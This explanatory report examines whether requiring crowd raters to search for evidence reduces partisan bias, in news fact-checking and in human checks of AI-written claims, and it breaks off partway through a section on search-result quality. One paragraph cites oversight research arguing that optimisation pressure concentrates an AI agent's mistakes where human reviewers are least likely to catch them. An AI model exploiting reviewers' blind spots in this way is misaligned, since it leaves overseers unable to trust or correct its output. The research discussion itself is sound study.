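# Does requiring raters to look up evidence reduce partisan bias, in crowd fact-checking and in human checks of AI claims?

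## The rating task and how partisan bias is measured

Crowd fact-checking means asking many ordinary people, instead of a few professionals, whether news is accurate. Social media companies turned to it because professional fact-checkers cannot keep up with what people post. Facebook's Community Review paid crowd workers to pick out doubtful items for its fact-checkers, and Twitter started a volunteer programme, Birdwatch, which is now called Community Notes on X. Companies that build AI systems similarly pay people to check statements a model has written, then use the verdicts to train the model or measure how often it is wrong. This checking is part of human oversight of AI, in which people check AI output to train, evaluate or correct a system.

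In both crowd fact-checking and human checks of AI claims, raters judge whether a claim or an article is accurate, and their political views can influence their verdicts. A search requirement, which makes raters look for outside evidence and usually link to it before they judge, might reduce this influence. Whether it works depends partly on how bias is measured, because "partisan bias" can mean several things, and a procedure may reduce one kind without changing another.

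### Judging an article and judging an AI-written sentence

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) tested three versions of the crowd task. In all three, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, opened a news article and rated it from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). In the first version, they did nothing else. In the second, they first had to search for evidence for or against the article, then paste in their search terms and a link to the best page. In the third, they read up to four links that earlier workers had found. Sources that other people or an AI system have found for the rater are called supplied evidence. The team used 368 articles and, in each version, collected 18 ratings of every article from liberals, 18 from moderates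 and 18 from conservatives. Workers counted as liberal only if they leaned both liberal and Democratic, and as conservative only if they leaned both conservative and Republican.

Some rating tasks cost less to run. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) showed 1,128 workers only headlines and opening lines, and a rating took about 36 seconds on average. The Michigan team paid 50 cents for a rating without research and a dollar for one with it.

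When raters find an article misleading, a platform can attach a warning to it, show it to fewer people, remove it, or send it to professional fact-checkers. If raters' mistakes were random, some would be too harsh and others too lenient, and the average over enough raters would be about right. Mistakes that follow party lines don't cancel out this way, so a mostly liberal crowd of any size could penalize accurate articles that conservatives like and spare misleading ones that liberals like.

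*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version of the other task, checking AI claims. The rater sees a user's question, the AI system's response and one sentence from that response to judge. In a sample item, the user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. The choices include accurate, inaccurate, unsupported and disputed, and a sentence counts as accurate only if every factual claim in it is correct. The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations with Google's chatbot in late 2023 and early 2024. Without AI help, individual raters in the first round matched the reference label, the verdict that a study treats as correct, 75.1% of the time. Raters were told to use online research, so the experiment has no group that judged without searching.

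People ask chatbots about politically contested subjects such as elections, vaccines and taxes. A partisan verdict on a chatbot's answer can do wider damage than a wrong rating of one news article, because training on human feedback rewards a model for answers that raters approve of. A mistake that raters share can therefore spread to later answers on the same subject. When a company uses the same raters to test the model, they also overlook the fault. Using AI raters, which are models that judge the accuracy of claims, does not remove the problem, because developers use human judgments to train and evaluate those models too, as Jain and colleagues point out.

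Researchers on AI oversight make the same distinction between random and systematic errors. A UK AI Security Institute post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, states formally that a procedure can overcome random noise in a human's answers by asking often enough, but has to ask different questions if the human is systematically wrong. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, also warns that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. AI output may make the problem worse because, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimisation pressure concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. That argument concerns agents doing safety research, but the same could plausibly happen with a chatbot whose raters share a political blind spot.

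### Disagreement, leniency and error

People use "partisan bias" for three things that can happen when a panel of liberals and a panel of conservatives rate the same claims. The panels may disagree with each other. Either panel may be lenient, accepting claims that suit its own side more readily than claims that suit the other. Either panel may also be in error, meaning that its ratings differ from the reference labels.

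Disagreement is the easiest to measure, since it takes nothing but the ratings. The partisan gap is the difference between the ratings that left-leaning and right-leaning raters give the same item. The cross-party correlation, which Resnick and colleagues report, takes the mean liberal rating and the mean conservative rating of each item and correlates the two across items. A value of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly in step, which is weaker than agreement. Here are three invented articles on the seven-point misleadingness scale, with two possible conservative panels:

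| Panel | Article A | Article B | Article C | Mean | Correlation with liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | |
| Conservatives, first case | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Conservatives, second case | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −1 |

In the first case the correlation is perfect even though the panels differ by a point on every article, because a constant difference doesn't affect a correlation. But a platform that warned readers about every article with a mean of 5 or more would flag two articles using the conservatives' ratings and only one using the liberals'. In the second case the panels have the same mean but hold opposite views of articles A and C. Because opposite disagreements cancel in the overall mean, researchers have to compute the partisan gap for each item and average its size regardless of sign, which gives about 2.7 points here.

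These numbers don't show which side is wrong. If the articles in the first case deserve 2, 4 and 6, the conservatives are too harsh. If they deserve 3, 5 and 7, the liberals are too mild, and if they deserve 1, 3 and 5, both panels are too harsh. Agreement wouldn't show that the panels are right either, because a search could lead everyone to the same inaccurate web page and the same wrong ratings.

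To measure leniency, psychologists borrow from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to give one answer. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, asked 141 Democrats and 133 Republicans to call 80 political headlines true or false. Half the headlines were true, and half of each kind favoured either party. Let H be the share of true headlines that a person calls true and FA the share of false headlines that the same person calls true, and let z convert a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

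truth sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

acceptance threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

A rater with a high threshold is reluctant to call headlines true. Myside bias is the threshold for headlines that favour the other party minus the threshold for headlines that favour one's own. It averaged 0.66 in this study, so participants were more willing to accept headlines that favoured their own party.

Discernment, a simpler measure related to d′, is the share of true items rated true minus the share of false items rated true. Participants accepted 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones, a discernment of 18 points. Discernment can completely fail to reflect leniency. For example, someone might accept 70% of true and 50% of false headlines that suit her party, but only 50% of true and 30% of false headlines that suit the other. Her discernment would be 20 points on both sets, yet her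 myside bias would be 0.52. A neutral reader who accepts 60% of all true headlines and 40% of all false ones would have the same discernment and also get 60% of answers right.

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. People called headlines true more often when the headlines matched their politics (an effect of 0.29, with a 95% credible interval from 0.22 to 0.37). The effect on their ability to tell true from false was 0.10, with an interval that just includes zero. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found a similar pattern for statements by politicians. Political agreement moved overall belief by about 0.66 and the ability to tell true from false by about 0.08.

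Which party looks more biased can also depend on whether the measure is leniency or accuracy. Sultan and colleagues found that Republicans were clearly worse than Democrats at telling true headlines from false ones, but found no credible difference in how far congenial content swayed each party. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* even suggests that congenial content swayed conservatives less than liberals.

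### Truth, group offset and noise

Resnick and colleagues offer a simple model that ties these ideas together:

Judgment = Truth + GroupOffset + RaterNoise

Truth is an article's correct rating, which nobody observes. GroupOffset is the distance between Truth and the average rating that a whole population, such as liberal Mechanical Turk workers, would give that article. RaterNoise is how far one person's rating departs from the group's average because of distraction, tiredness or individual quirks. GroupOffset combines imperfect expertise and ideological bias, and the Michigan team concedes that it cannot separate the two with its data.

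Averaging over n independent raters divides the variance of the noise by n but does not change the offset. Among workers who had to search, the ratings of two random individuals correlated at 0.47, and the means of two random groups of eighteen correlated at 0.94. The means of eighteen liberals and eighteen conservatives correlated at 0.88. The drop from 0.94 to 0.88 indicates that the two parties have different offsets, and the gap between 0.94 and 1 is noise. Anything that makes individual raters more consistent will raise the cross-party correlation, even if neither party's offset changes. A higher correlation under a search requirement is therefore weaker evidence of reduced partisanship than it first appears.

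A search requirement could change raters' errors but not Truth. Noise could fall because raters who have looked something up guess less, or rise because each of them lands on different pages. The expertise component of the offset should shrink where one side lacked facts that a search turns up. The ideological component could shrink if raters meet evidence they would otherwise have avoided, or grow if they choose search terms and pages that favour their side. If the top results are poor, both groups' offsets could also move together, away from Truth, which would lower accuracy without changing the partisan gap.

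### When the reference label leans

Measuring error requires a stand-in for the truth. Resnick and colleagues used the judgments of four journalists who had just completed a selective mid-career fellowship. They treat journalists' judgments as the best available indicator, an "alloyed gold standard", because journalists may have an offset of their own. The liberal workers agreed with the journalists more closely than the conservative workers did, but the team says it cannot determine whether the liberals were nearer the truth or shared the journalists' lean. In the first case of the invented example, journalist labels of 2, 4 and 6 make the liberals perfect and the conservatives a point too harsh. If the true ratings were 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5, both groups would be off by half a point.

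Allen and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers, whose ratings correlated with one another less on political articles (0.56) than on non-political ones (0.69). All three chose the same category for only 49.3% of articles. Democrats in the crowd matched the fact-checkers better than Republicans did. Allen and colleagues also cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans, and half of Americans overall, called fact-checkers biased.

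The Michigan journalists filled in the same form as the workers who had to search, so they searched too. This complicates comparisons between the two groups, because workers and journalists who find the same published fact-check will agree more, whether or not that fact-check is right.

Some evidence counts against a strong partisan lean in expert labels. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* cites an extremely high correlation between the quality ratings that fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of laypeople give to news sites. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) relied on agreement among diverse Community Notes users instead of fact-checkers, and found that those users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Both results make it harder to blame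 every partisan difference on the experts, but they concern whole outlets and the sharing of posts, so they cannot establish the right label for a single disputed claim.

The same problem can affect the labels for AI claims. Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict of three specially trained raters, then reviewed some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate. Taking the majority removes some noise, but any bias that all three raters share remains in the label.

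### The comparison that the AI question needs

The partisan gap can be measured without reference labels, so it is the natural starting point for AI claims. An experimenter would randomly assign liberals and conservatives to judge claims with or without a search requirement, and give everyone both AI-written and human-written claims on matched topics. For each kind of claim, the effect of the requirement is the gap without it minus the gap with it. If the requirement cut the gap from 1.5 points to 1.0 on human-written claims but only from 1.5 to 1.4 on AI-written claims, the evidence from news would overstate the benefit for AI claims fivefold. The experimenter would still need reference labels to tell whether a narrower gap meant better judgments.

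No known experiment randomises a search requirement among politically opposed raters of AI claims. Resnick and colleagues provide that comparison for human-written news. Jain and colleagues studied AI-written sentences, but they measured accuracy, not the gap between parties. Manghi, of LUISS Guido Carli University, had the same participants classify human-written and AI-generated news. Their average accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, and their mistakes depended on whether the news matched their ideology, but the study did not test the effect of searching.

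*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) has the largest set of ratings, with 208,152 evaluations of AI responses by 7,434 people. Liberals approved of the default responses more than conservatives did for every model tested except Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. But a person can disapprove of an answer while accepting every fact in it, so the gap in approval does not show that liberals and conservatives judged the accuracy of the responses differently.

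## The case that searching for evidence reduces partisan bias

The closest test of a search requirement used human-written news articles. Resnick and colleagues collected the ratings in 2020 and published the final paper in *Collective Intelligence* in 2023. They compared workers who did no research, workers who searched for evidence, and workers who read the links the searchers had found.

Raters who look nothing up have to judge a story by how well it fits what they already believe and how much they trust the outlet, and liberals and conservatives differ on both. Outside evidence gives raters something else to judge by. Having to provide a link may also make them more careful, since it is harder to give a verdict that no page supports. The review group helps separate these two effects because its members received evidence without having to look for it.

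### How the experiment worked

*Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick, 2022) describes the articles in detail and analyses further answers from the search group. Facebook, which funded the research, provided articles that its algorithms had flagged as likely to benefit from fact-checking. The researchers used 207 of these, all with a factual claim in the headline or opening lines. For each of 33 days between November 2019 and February 2020, they also took the most popular article from each of five kinds of outlet: liberal mainstream, conservative mainstream, liberal low-quality, conservative low-quality, and low-quality with no clear leaning. This added 165 articles. Four articles went offline during the study, which left 368.

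The journalists who served as the benchmark gave 181 articles a mean misleadingness score below 3 and 92 a score above 5, so about a hundred fell in the disputed range between. One article that was easy to check quoted Bill Clinton as saying that allegations of sexual misconduct should disqualify a man from public office. It came from the Babylon Bee, a satire site that carries a disclaimer on every page, and searchers gave it an average score of 6.0. Another article, which averaged 3.5, described a real event at which Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg consulted a printed Constitution before answering a question about the 14th Amendment. The article then added a jab at justices who care more about politics than the text. A search can confirm that the event happened, but it can't settle whether the jab makes the article misleading.

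Before they could start, workers had to rate a sample article, pass a quiz on the instructions within two attempts and answer at least two of four political knowledge questions correctly. When searchers submitted a link, the software rejected it if it was not a valid web address, pointed back to the article's own site or led to a page of Google results. It did not check the quality of the linked page. Searchers spent a median of 3 minutes and 50 seconds on each article and earned $1 per rating, or just over $15 an hour.

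The team chose the review group's links from those that each political group had submitted, so a conservative reviewer would normally see pages that liberals had picked as well as ones that conservatives had picked. Unlike raters who search alone, reviewers don't choose their own search terms, and they all read the same evidence for a given article.

### Agreement and accuracy

Liberals and conservatives agreed more in both groups that saw evidence.

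| | No research | Own search | Reviewed links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-party correlation, all articles | 0.819 | 0.876 | 0.904 |
| Agreement among individual raters (ICC) | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.510 |
| Cross-party correlation, political articles from Facebook | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Cross-party correlation, popular articles | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in individual ratings that comes from differences between articles rather than differences between people rating the same article. It would be 1 if raters always agreed on each article's score.

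A rise from 0.819 to 0.876 sounds small, partly because correlations near 1 are hard to read. If the liberal means and the conservative means each have a standard deviation of s across articles, and the correlation between them is r, then the difference between the two means has a standard deviation of

s × √(2 × (1 − r))

Suppose s is 1.5 points on the seven-point scale in every group. The typical difference between the parties is then about 0.90 points without research, 0.75 after a search and 0.66 after reviewing links. Searching reduces the difference by 17% and reviewing links reduces it by 27%, and these percentages hold for any s that is the same in all three groups. The Michigan team did not report these figures, which are rough conversions and leave out any constant difference in how harshly the parties rate. They still suggest that both methods usefully reduce the partisan gap but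 leave most of it in place.

To measure accuracy, the team set aside the ratings of one of the four journalists and measured how closely panels of one, two or three of the others matched them. The researchers then worked out how many crowd workers it took to match the held-out journalist equally well. In the search group, panels of sixteen or more workers did better than panels of three journalists. Sixteen ratings cost $16 and take about an hour of combined work.

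Ratings matched the journalists' best when raters searched on their own, but raters agreed with each other most when they reviewed links. Reviewers of an article all read the same few pages, so their ratings converge whether or not those pages are accurate. Searchers read different pages and disagree more, but many of their mistakes are independent and cancel out in the average.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose one reviewer's rating has an error variance of 1.0, of which 0.3 comes from weaknesses in the links that all reviewers read. One searcher's rating has an error variance of 1.2, of which only 0.1 is shared with other searchers. A single reviewer is then more accurate than a single searcher. But averaging eighteen people's ratings divides only the unshared variance by eighteen, so the panel of searchers is clearly more accurate, with an error variance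 of 0.1 + 1.1/18, or about 0.16, compared with 0.3 + 0.7/18, or about 0.34, for the reviewers.

The searchers may have done better because they and the journalists came across the same published fact-checks. The search group may also have contained more careful people.

In the University of Michigan's news article *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers’ misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias* (2023), Resnick recommended using crowd workers when journalists are too expensive or unavailable, "but only if you ask the crowdworkers to do some searching". The overall results support that advice, but the results for political articles, where partisan bias matters most, support it less well.

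### Whether less noise explains the gain

Individual raters were more consistent in the groups that saw evidence. This reduction in noise alone could have raised the cross-party correlation, even if each party's offset stayed the same. The estimate below of how much of the gain came from less noise is a new calculation from the published ICCs, which Resnick and colleagues did not make.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average, meaning the correlation to expect between the averages of two similar panels. For k raters and an ICC of ρ, it is

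reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With eighteen raters, the reliability is 0.93 in the no-research group, 0.94 in the search group and 0.95 in the review group. The search figure matches the 0.94 correlation that the team found between two random groups of eighteen searchers. Dividing each cross-party correlation by that group's reliability estimates what the correlation would be if both panels were large enough to eliminate noise.

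| | No research | Own search | Reviewed links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed cross-party correlation | 0.819 | 0.876 | 0.904 |
| Estimated reliability of an 18-rater mean | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Estimated correlation without noise | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Less noise accounts for roughly a seventh of the improvement from searching and a fifth of the improvement from reviewing links. If the underlying correlation had stayed at 0.88 and only the noise had fallen, the observed correlation would have risen from 0.819 to about 0.83 in the search group and 0.84 in the review group, but it reached 0.876 and 0.904 respectively. The remaining improvement suggests that the parties' offsets moved closer together.

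The correction makes the correlations slightly too high, because the ICC pools liberals, moderates and conservatives and so counts some of the disagreement between parties as noise. This error is probably largest in the no-research group, where the parties disagreed most, so the true effect of evidence may be somewhat bigger than the table shows.

A platform could spend the extra 50 cents that a search costs on a second rater who does no research. By the same estimate, doubling each party's panel of such raters to thirty-six would raise the cross-party correlation only to about 0.85. Even an unlimited number of them would raise it only to about 0.88, which eighteen searchers from each party already achieved. Paying for searches is therefore the better use of the money if the aim is to bring the parties' ratings closer together.

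### Political articles

The effect of evidence differed greatly between the two sources of articles. On the political articles from Facebook, the cross-party correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.81 when raters searched for evidence and to 0.79 when they reviewed links. By the same conversion as before, the typical difference between the parties shrank by about a fifth. On the popular articles, searching made no difference and reviewing links made very little.

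One explanation is that the popular articles were easier to judge without research. The researchers picked them from mainstream and low-quality outlets, so a rater who recognised the outlet already had a strong clue. Atreja and colleagues cite earlier work in which Democratic and Republican crowd workers largely agreed on which news sites were mainstream and which were hyper-partisan or fake. For the articles that Facebook's algorithms had picked out as doubtful, what raters found by searching could add more.

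But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a correlation of 0.83 is well below the 0.93 or so that panels of eighteen are reliable enough to reach. Liberals and conservatives still disagreed about some popular articles, and searching didn't help them agree. Perhaps they disagreed less about facts that a search could turn up than about slant and emphasis, as with the Ginsburg article. The experiment did not test this. A platform that mostly checks popular news should expect a smaller benefit than the overall figures suggest.

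On political articles, the parties' ratings moved closer together, but the crowd's ratings did not match the journalists' any better. The searches may still have been useful. For example, journalists might rate an article 4, while without research liberals rate it 3 and conservatives rate it 5, so a balanced crowd averages 4. If searching moves those ratings to 3.5 and 4.5, both parties are closer to the journalists, but the average is still 4. Partisan biases in opposite directions already partly cancel out in a balanced crowd, so reducing them makes little difference to the crowd's verdict.

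The same result could arise if search results pulled both parties away from the journalists' verdict on some articles and towards it on others. Or the journalists may lean politically themselves, as liberals' closer agreement with them might suggest. Agreement with the journalists would then be a poor test of accuracy on these articles. For political news, then, the Michigan experiment provides good evidence that a search requirement reduces disagreement between parties, but little evidence that it makes a balanced crowd more accurate.

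### Who stayed in the search group

The team assigned workers to the three groups at random, but many dropped out before rating anything, and the dropout rate differed between groups. About 41% of those assigned to the no-research group passed the qualification stage, compared with 39% in the review group and 28% in the search group. In the search group, 2,185 people signed up, 622 qualified and 500 rated at least one article. The most likely reason for the difference is that searching takes effort, so people who dislike effort left.

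That could skew the comparison, because the raters who remained may have been more diligent, better at using search engines or less partisan to begin with. They might have agreed more across party lines even without searching.

The difference was much smaller by the time people started rating. Of those assigned to each group, 26% became raters in the no-research group, 23% in the search group and 25% in the review group. This is reassuring, but the raters in each group could still have been different kinds of people. Suppose a quarter of the workers assigned to each group were careful and all of them qualified. Careful workers would then make up 61% of those who qualified in the no-research group and 89% in the search group. If people then left at random, the proportions would be the same among raters.

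Selection can hardly explain the review group's result. This group had the highest cross-party correlation of all, but its qualification rate was almost the same as the no-research group's, so the two groups probably contained similar people. The most secure conclusion from the experiment is therefore that reading evidence brings liberals and conservatives closer together. Searching for it probably has the same effect, but this is less certain. A better design would put everyone through the same qualification task, including a search, before assigning them to groups.

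A second weakness is that a small number of people did much of the rating. The search group had 247 liberals but only 146 conservatives, and each article needed eighteen ratings from each side. Conservatives therefore had to give about 45 ratings each on average, but the median conservative gave 17. One worker rated all 368 articles. Because many articles were rated by the same conservatives, the experiment contains less independent information about conservatives than you would expect from nearly 60,000 ratings. If a few prolific conservatives were unusually moderate in their judgments, they could have affected the correlation across the whole set.

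### Partisan differences that survived the search

After the searchers had looked for evidence and rated how misleading each article was, Atreja and colleagues asked them what a social media platform should do about it. They could ask for a warning label, reduced distribution, removal or no action.

Liberals and conservatives wanted about the same amount of action overall, but often on different articles. A majority of liberals wanted a label on 118 articles, and a majority of conservatives on 108. For articles from outlets with no known political bias, the share of liberals who wanted an action and the share of conservatives who wanted it correlated at 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the action. The correlations fell to between 0.64 and 0.80 for articles from conservative outlets, and to between 0.55 and 0.68 for articles from liberal outlets.

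In the regression results, conservative raters had nearly three times liberal raters' odds of wanting a label on an article from a liberal outlet, but less than half liberal raters' odds when the outlet was conservative.

Atreja and colleagues had no comparable answers from people who did not search, so the partisan differences might have been even larger without the search requirement. Raters' preferences for action also depend on their values, such as how much they worry about censorship, and possibly on strategy, since a rater may want to protect articles that help her side. Still, the results show that there can be a large partisan gap even when raters must search, especially for articles from partisan outlets. A platform that asks raters what it should do, and not only whether an article is misleading, should expect that gap.

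### Later studies and fresh news

There is no known direct replication of the Michigan experiment. Other researchers have required raters to supply links, but they did not include a comparison group that judged without searching.

Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, had 600 American workers judge 120 statements by American politicians and 60 by Australian ones. For each judgment, workers had to provide a link they found with a search engine that the researchers controlled. The engine hid the fact-checking sites that supplied the reference labels, so workers couldn't copy the answers. The workers' most common sources were Wikipedia and YouTube, and no one looked past the first page of results.

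Agreement among individual workers was close to zero by a standard measure, but their averages separated true statements from false ones reasonably well once the researchers merged neighbouring categories. Liberals were better than conservatives at telling true from false, by 0.45 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.88), though accuracy did not differ significantly by party identification. So requiring a link does not guarantee agreement or remove political differences in accuracy. But the conditions were harsher than in Michigan. Workers earned $1.50 for eleven statements, or about 14 cents each, and had to spend at least two seconds on each one. Low pay may have led to quick and careless searches.

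Evidence on leniency from the same line of research is mixed. Draws, La Barbera and colleagues, in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022), examined another 200 workers' judgments of the same 180 statements. The workers rated statements as more truthful than experts did, and this tendency was slightly stronger, mainly among Republicans, for statements that suited their own politics. The finding was exploratory, and the team used it to form hypotheses for a new experiment. That experiment found no interaction between the worker's party and the party behind the statement, according to Soprano's *In Crowd Veritas* (2023).

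Community Notes on X also requires links, but only from the people who write notes, who must cite external sources (*Request a Note*, 2025). The users who rate the notes do not have to search, so they are closer to the Michigan review group, since someone else has supplied the evidence. In *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025), Solovev and Pröllochs found that the odds of a "helpful" rating were 2.33 times higher for notes with an external link, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). Notes that linked to strongly biased sources, whether left or right, did worse. These results fit the idea that people on both sides respond to good evidence. But they are observational, and writers who find a solid source may also write clearer notes about simpler claims. The raters also judged helpfulness rather than accuracy.

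The age of the Michigan articles may limit the results more than any of this. The popular articles were already months old when the workers saw them, so journalists had had time to publish corrections, follow-up stories and fact-checks that a search could find. A platform has to decide about a story while it is spreading, often within hours, when a search may find little except the false version. Experiments with fresh news have been less encouraging. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* measured people's judgments in real time and found that encouraging them to search online increased belief in both true and false news. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) found across five experiments that searching made people more likely to believe false articles.

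## The case that searching can mislead raters

Social media companies, civil society groups and government agencies have told people to search online when they doubt a news story. Aslett and colleagues noticed that hardly anyone had tested this advice. They predicted that searching would make people more likely to believe false articles, and it did in all five of their experiments. Their results are the strongest evidence against requiring raters to search, although they bear more on accuracy than on partisan bias.

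### Five experiments

On each day of a study, the team took the most popular new article from each of five kinds of mainstream and low-quality outlet. The popular articles in the Michigan experiment came from the same five kinds. In four of the five studies, participants saw the articles within two or three days of publication, when fact-checking organisations had rarely published anything about them. Six professional fact-checkers from national news organisations rated the same articles, and the team used their most common verdict as the reference label. Participants could call an article true, call it false or misleading, or say they could not tell.

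The first and fifth studies compared separate groups of people, one of which searched before judging. In the other three, each participant judged an article, then searched and judged it again. The third study gave the second study's articles to new participants three to six months after publication. The fourth, in June 2020, used only articles about COVID-19. The first four studies only encouraged participants to search, so some may not have done so. The fifth came closest to requiring a search. Its participants, from Mechanical Turk, had to search with Google to earn their full pay, and a browser plug-in recorded the results they saw.

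The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of participants who called an article true. The discernment column, calculated for this report, is the effect on true articles minus the effect on false ones.

| Study | Design | False articles | True articles | Discernment | True articles from low-quality outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 | +10.5 |
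| 2 | Before and after, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 | +8.1 |
| 3 | Before and after, articles months old | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 | +11.5 |
| 4 | Before and after, new COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 | +8.5 |
| 5 | Separate groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 | +23.0 |

In the first four studies, searching made people about a fifth more likely to call a false article true. In the second study, 17.6% of people who had called a false article false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had called it true changed their answer to false.

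The effect on false articles does not seem to depend on the exact instructions, since an extra experiment with different wording produced similar results. Participants who searched without encouragement were also more likely to believe false articles, but they chose to search, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### A general rise in belief

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, though in the fourth study that increase could have been due to chance. In the first study, the increases for true and false articles were nearly the same. About 30% of the people who did not search called the false articles true. If 60% of them called the true articles true, searching would have raised the share to 35.7% for false articles and 67.2% for true ones. Truth sensitivity, d′, would barely change, from 0.78 to 0.81, but the acceptance threshold, c, would fall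 from 0.14 to −0.04. Searching therefore made people readier to call any article true, without making them much better or worse at telling true from false.

*Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* probably reports the same data as the first study, since the team and design are the same and the effects are almost identical (7.1 points for true articles and 5.9 for false ones). It should therefore not count as a separate replication. But it also reports that searching had no detectable effect on how often participants correctly called a false article false. The extra "true" answers for false articles must therefore have come mainly from people who would otherwise have said they could not tell. Perhaps they found other pages about the same story and took them as confirmation.

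Discernment rose in the two studies with separate groups and fell in the three before-and-after studies. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that only the fall in the second study is larger than chance would easily produce, but the pattern probably has something to do with the design. The effect of searching on false articles was as large in the before-and-after studies as in the first study, and only the effect on true articles was smaller. People who have already given an answer may want to stick to it, but that should make both effects smaller.

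A possible explanation is that some people change their answer simply because they are asked again. Suppose that 60% of participants first call the true articles true and 30% call the false ones true. If a tenth of them then answer again by tossing a coin, those shares become 59% and 32%, and discernment drops by three points even if the search had no effect. The before-and-after studies had no group that judged twice without searching, so they cannot rule this out. The studies with separate groups avoid this problem and are closer to a search requirement, under which raters search before they give a verdict. They provide good evidence that searching makes raters more credulous, but no evidence that it makes them worse at telling true articles from false ones.

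The effect of searching also depends on the type of outlet. In the before-and-after studies, searching did little or nothing for true articles from mainstream outlets, perhaps because most people already believed them. In the groups that did not search, 65% to 80% of ratings of these articles were correct. In every study, searching increased belief in true articles from low-quality outlets more than it increased belief in false articles. If most of the false articles also came from low-quality outlets, which seems likely, then searching improved discernment among articles from those outlets by 1 to 12 points. A platform that mainly sends its raters such articles might benefit from requiring a search, even though the overall results look poor.

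If searching makes raters more lenient towards every article by about the same amount, a platform could also adjust for this by attaching warnings at a lower average level of suspicion. This adjustment would not work if searching made raters much more lenient towards some false articles than others, and the evidence on search results suggests that searching might do this.

### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for search queries that turn up few or no results. Golebiewski and boyd, in *Data Voids*, describe how manipulators exploit them to expose people to falsehoods. For raters, a data void is a topic with few reliable pages, so unreliable ones fill the results. According to Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, people created some voids deliberately by inventing terms and building up material around them, so that anyone who searched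 for a term would find more of that material.

Data voids can also form without anyone planning them. Low-quality sites often copy stories from one another, so a search for one version finds others that seem to confirm it. Mainstream outlets may never cover the story. Fact-checkers never examine most false stories, and when they do examine one, they may take days or weeks to publish.

In the fifth study's plug-in data, 38% of people who searched about a false article saw at least one unreliable site in their Google results, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true article. The team counted a site as unreliable if it scored below 60 on the 0-to-100 scale used by NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites.

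When people searched by pasting in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of those queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of this difference arose because the search returned the original article. Excluding the original article, the figures were 57% and 18%.

One false article had a headline that began "U.S. faces engineered famine". Reliable outlets were unlikely to use the phrase "engineered famine". At least one unreliable site appeared in the results for 63% of the queries that included the phrase, and for none of the queries that used "famine" without "engineered". Including that one word could therefore determine whether a rater found ordinary reporting on food supplies or pages that repeated the story.

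A rule against copying headlines into searches would help, but most of the problem would remain. Only about 9% of queries were exact copies of a headline or address. If 77% of those and 21% of the rest returned an unreliable site, then people had chosen their own words in about three-quarters of the queries that returned one.

Raters can't rely on the search engine to warn them either. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) examined a very large set of queries that people had told others to search for. While Google was using its low-quality warning banners, it showed them for only 0.02% of these queries. Under the paper's own definitions, up to fifty times as many results pages counted as data voids. Many of the queries that triggered a banner later returned low-quality sites with no warning. Fifty times 0.02% is only 1%, so data voids may be rare among searches in general.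 But raters who check doubtful news are much more likely to encounter them, because they search for the distinctive claims and phrases of false stories.

A search requirement could encourage people to create data voids. Resnick and colleagues warn that if platforms begin to rely on crowd ratings, people who spread disinformation might plant pages of false "corroborating evidence" and link to them to raise their search rankings.

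### Whether poor results cause false belief

Searching raised belief in false articles among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable news sites. It made no difference among people who saw only very reliable sites, with NewsGuard scores above 85. When the team divided all the searchers into four groups by the average quality of their results, belief was higher than in the no-search group for the two groups with the worst results, but not for the two with the best.

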